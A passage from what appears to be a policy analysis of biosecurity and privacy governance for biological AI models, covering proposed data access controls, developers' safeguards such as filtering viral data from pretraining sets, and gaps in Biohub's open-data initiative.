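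More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, although Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that they endorsed this specific framework. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a senior author of both papers, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet". Pannu has received research funding and consulting fees from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, so people close to Biohub have probably heard this argument.

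Critics worry that access controls could delay defensive research, especially at the start of an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, notes that scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Vaccine developers were using the genome and early laboratory studies before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Some of those studies measured properties that would probably have placed them in level 3 or 4.

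The proposal would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in January 2020 an expert panel would have had to recognise the danger before anyone knew its scale. Even a delay of a few weeks could have been harmful. An exemption that started automatically when a health agency reported an unexplained cluster of cases would largely solve this problem. Officials could restore the restrictions later if the cluster proved minor, though they could not recall data that scientists had already shared.

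The US government has not yet gone as far. Pannu (2025) asked Congress to have the White House's science office draw up a framework for biological data controls. In July 2026, the White House instead issued a policy directing the office to convene a group to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy's main restrictions concern laboratory work that creates or modifies dangerous agents, including agents designed on a computer. Even these restrictions have drawn a complaint like the one about data. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) said that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

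### What model developers have done

With no agreed rules, developers have chosen their own safeguards. The most common one for open biological models is to leave some viral data out of the training set. The Arc Institute did this with Evo 2, a model of DNA, by excluding viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi. EvolutionaryScale, now part of Biohub, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the open version of ESM3, an earlier protein model.

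Leaving data out does weaken a model in the intended area. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested this with the UK's AI Security Institute in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They trained versions of the older ESM-2 model with and without viral proteins. Larger models usually predict the effects of mutations better. In models trained without viral data, this improvement was 36% as large for viral proteins and 99% as large for other proteins as in models trained with it. The loss varied greatly between virus families and was small for some. Leaving out viral data also makes a model less useful to people who design vaccines.

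Filtering pretraining data is not a durable safeguard, because people with the model and suitable data can use modest resources to restore most of the lost performance. Developers have sometimes cited such filtering as a reason to publish their models, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), so this weakens an argument for open release. It also strengthens the case for controlling the most dangerous new data at the source.

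Other developers review the risks or limit who gets the model. Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 specialists before it released AlphaFold 3 in 2024, and later gave the model itself only to academic researchers who applied. In July 2026, it published a joint approach with Isomorphic Labs to using AI to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats (Google DeepMind, 2026). But according to Axios, the researchers behind the data proposal warn that developers often release new biological models "without conducting basic safety assessments".

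Biohub assessed the protein models it released openly in May. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, the paper on ESMFold2 devotes a page to biosecurity and has at least one biosecurity expert among its authors. The paper argues that the model is safe because it predicts viral mutations no better than earlier models. This is evidence that the release added little risk in that area, but it does not show that the earlier models were safe or rule out other kinds of misuse. Biohub did not describe its safeguards in detail. Secrecy may make them harder to defeat, but it also prevents outsiders from judging them.

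### What the initiative has published

The initiative's two main announcements set no rules on donor privacy or misuse. In April Biohub published a statement from the Wellcome Genome Campus praising projects that "safely make data available", without explaining what that requires. The October announcement, Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026), does not specify who may see donors' raw data or how Biohub will treat data on pathogens. Biohub's *Privacy Policy* (2026) covers personal information from people who use its websites and services, not tissue donors' genetic data.

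Biohub's partners have their own rules on access and privacy. NIH controls access to many human sequences, and the Human Cell Atlas allows both open and managed access. Partners in Britain and Sweden must follow privacy laws that treat genetic data as especially sensitive and can still apply after a laboratory removes the donor's name. Biohub's planned single point of access could let scientists apply once for several collections. A common identifier for each donor, unlike the harmless ones for genes and cell types, would let users combine details from separate studies and make that person easier to recognise.

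Biohub should publish a common policy before it releases the first dataset. Work on consent forms should start sooner, because laboratories will collect tissue well before then. Donors should know that their data may become public and that, under the embargo, the companies may use some of it before the public can.
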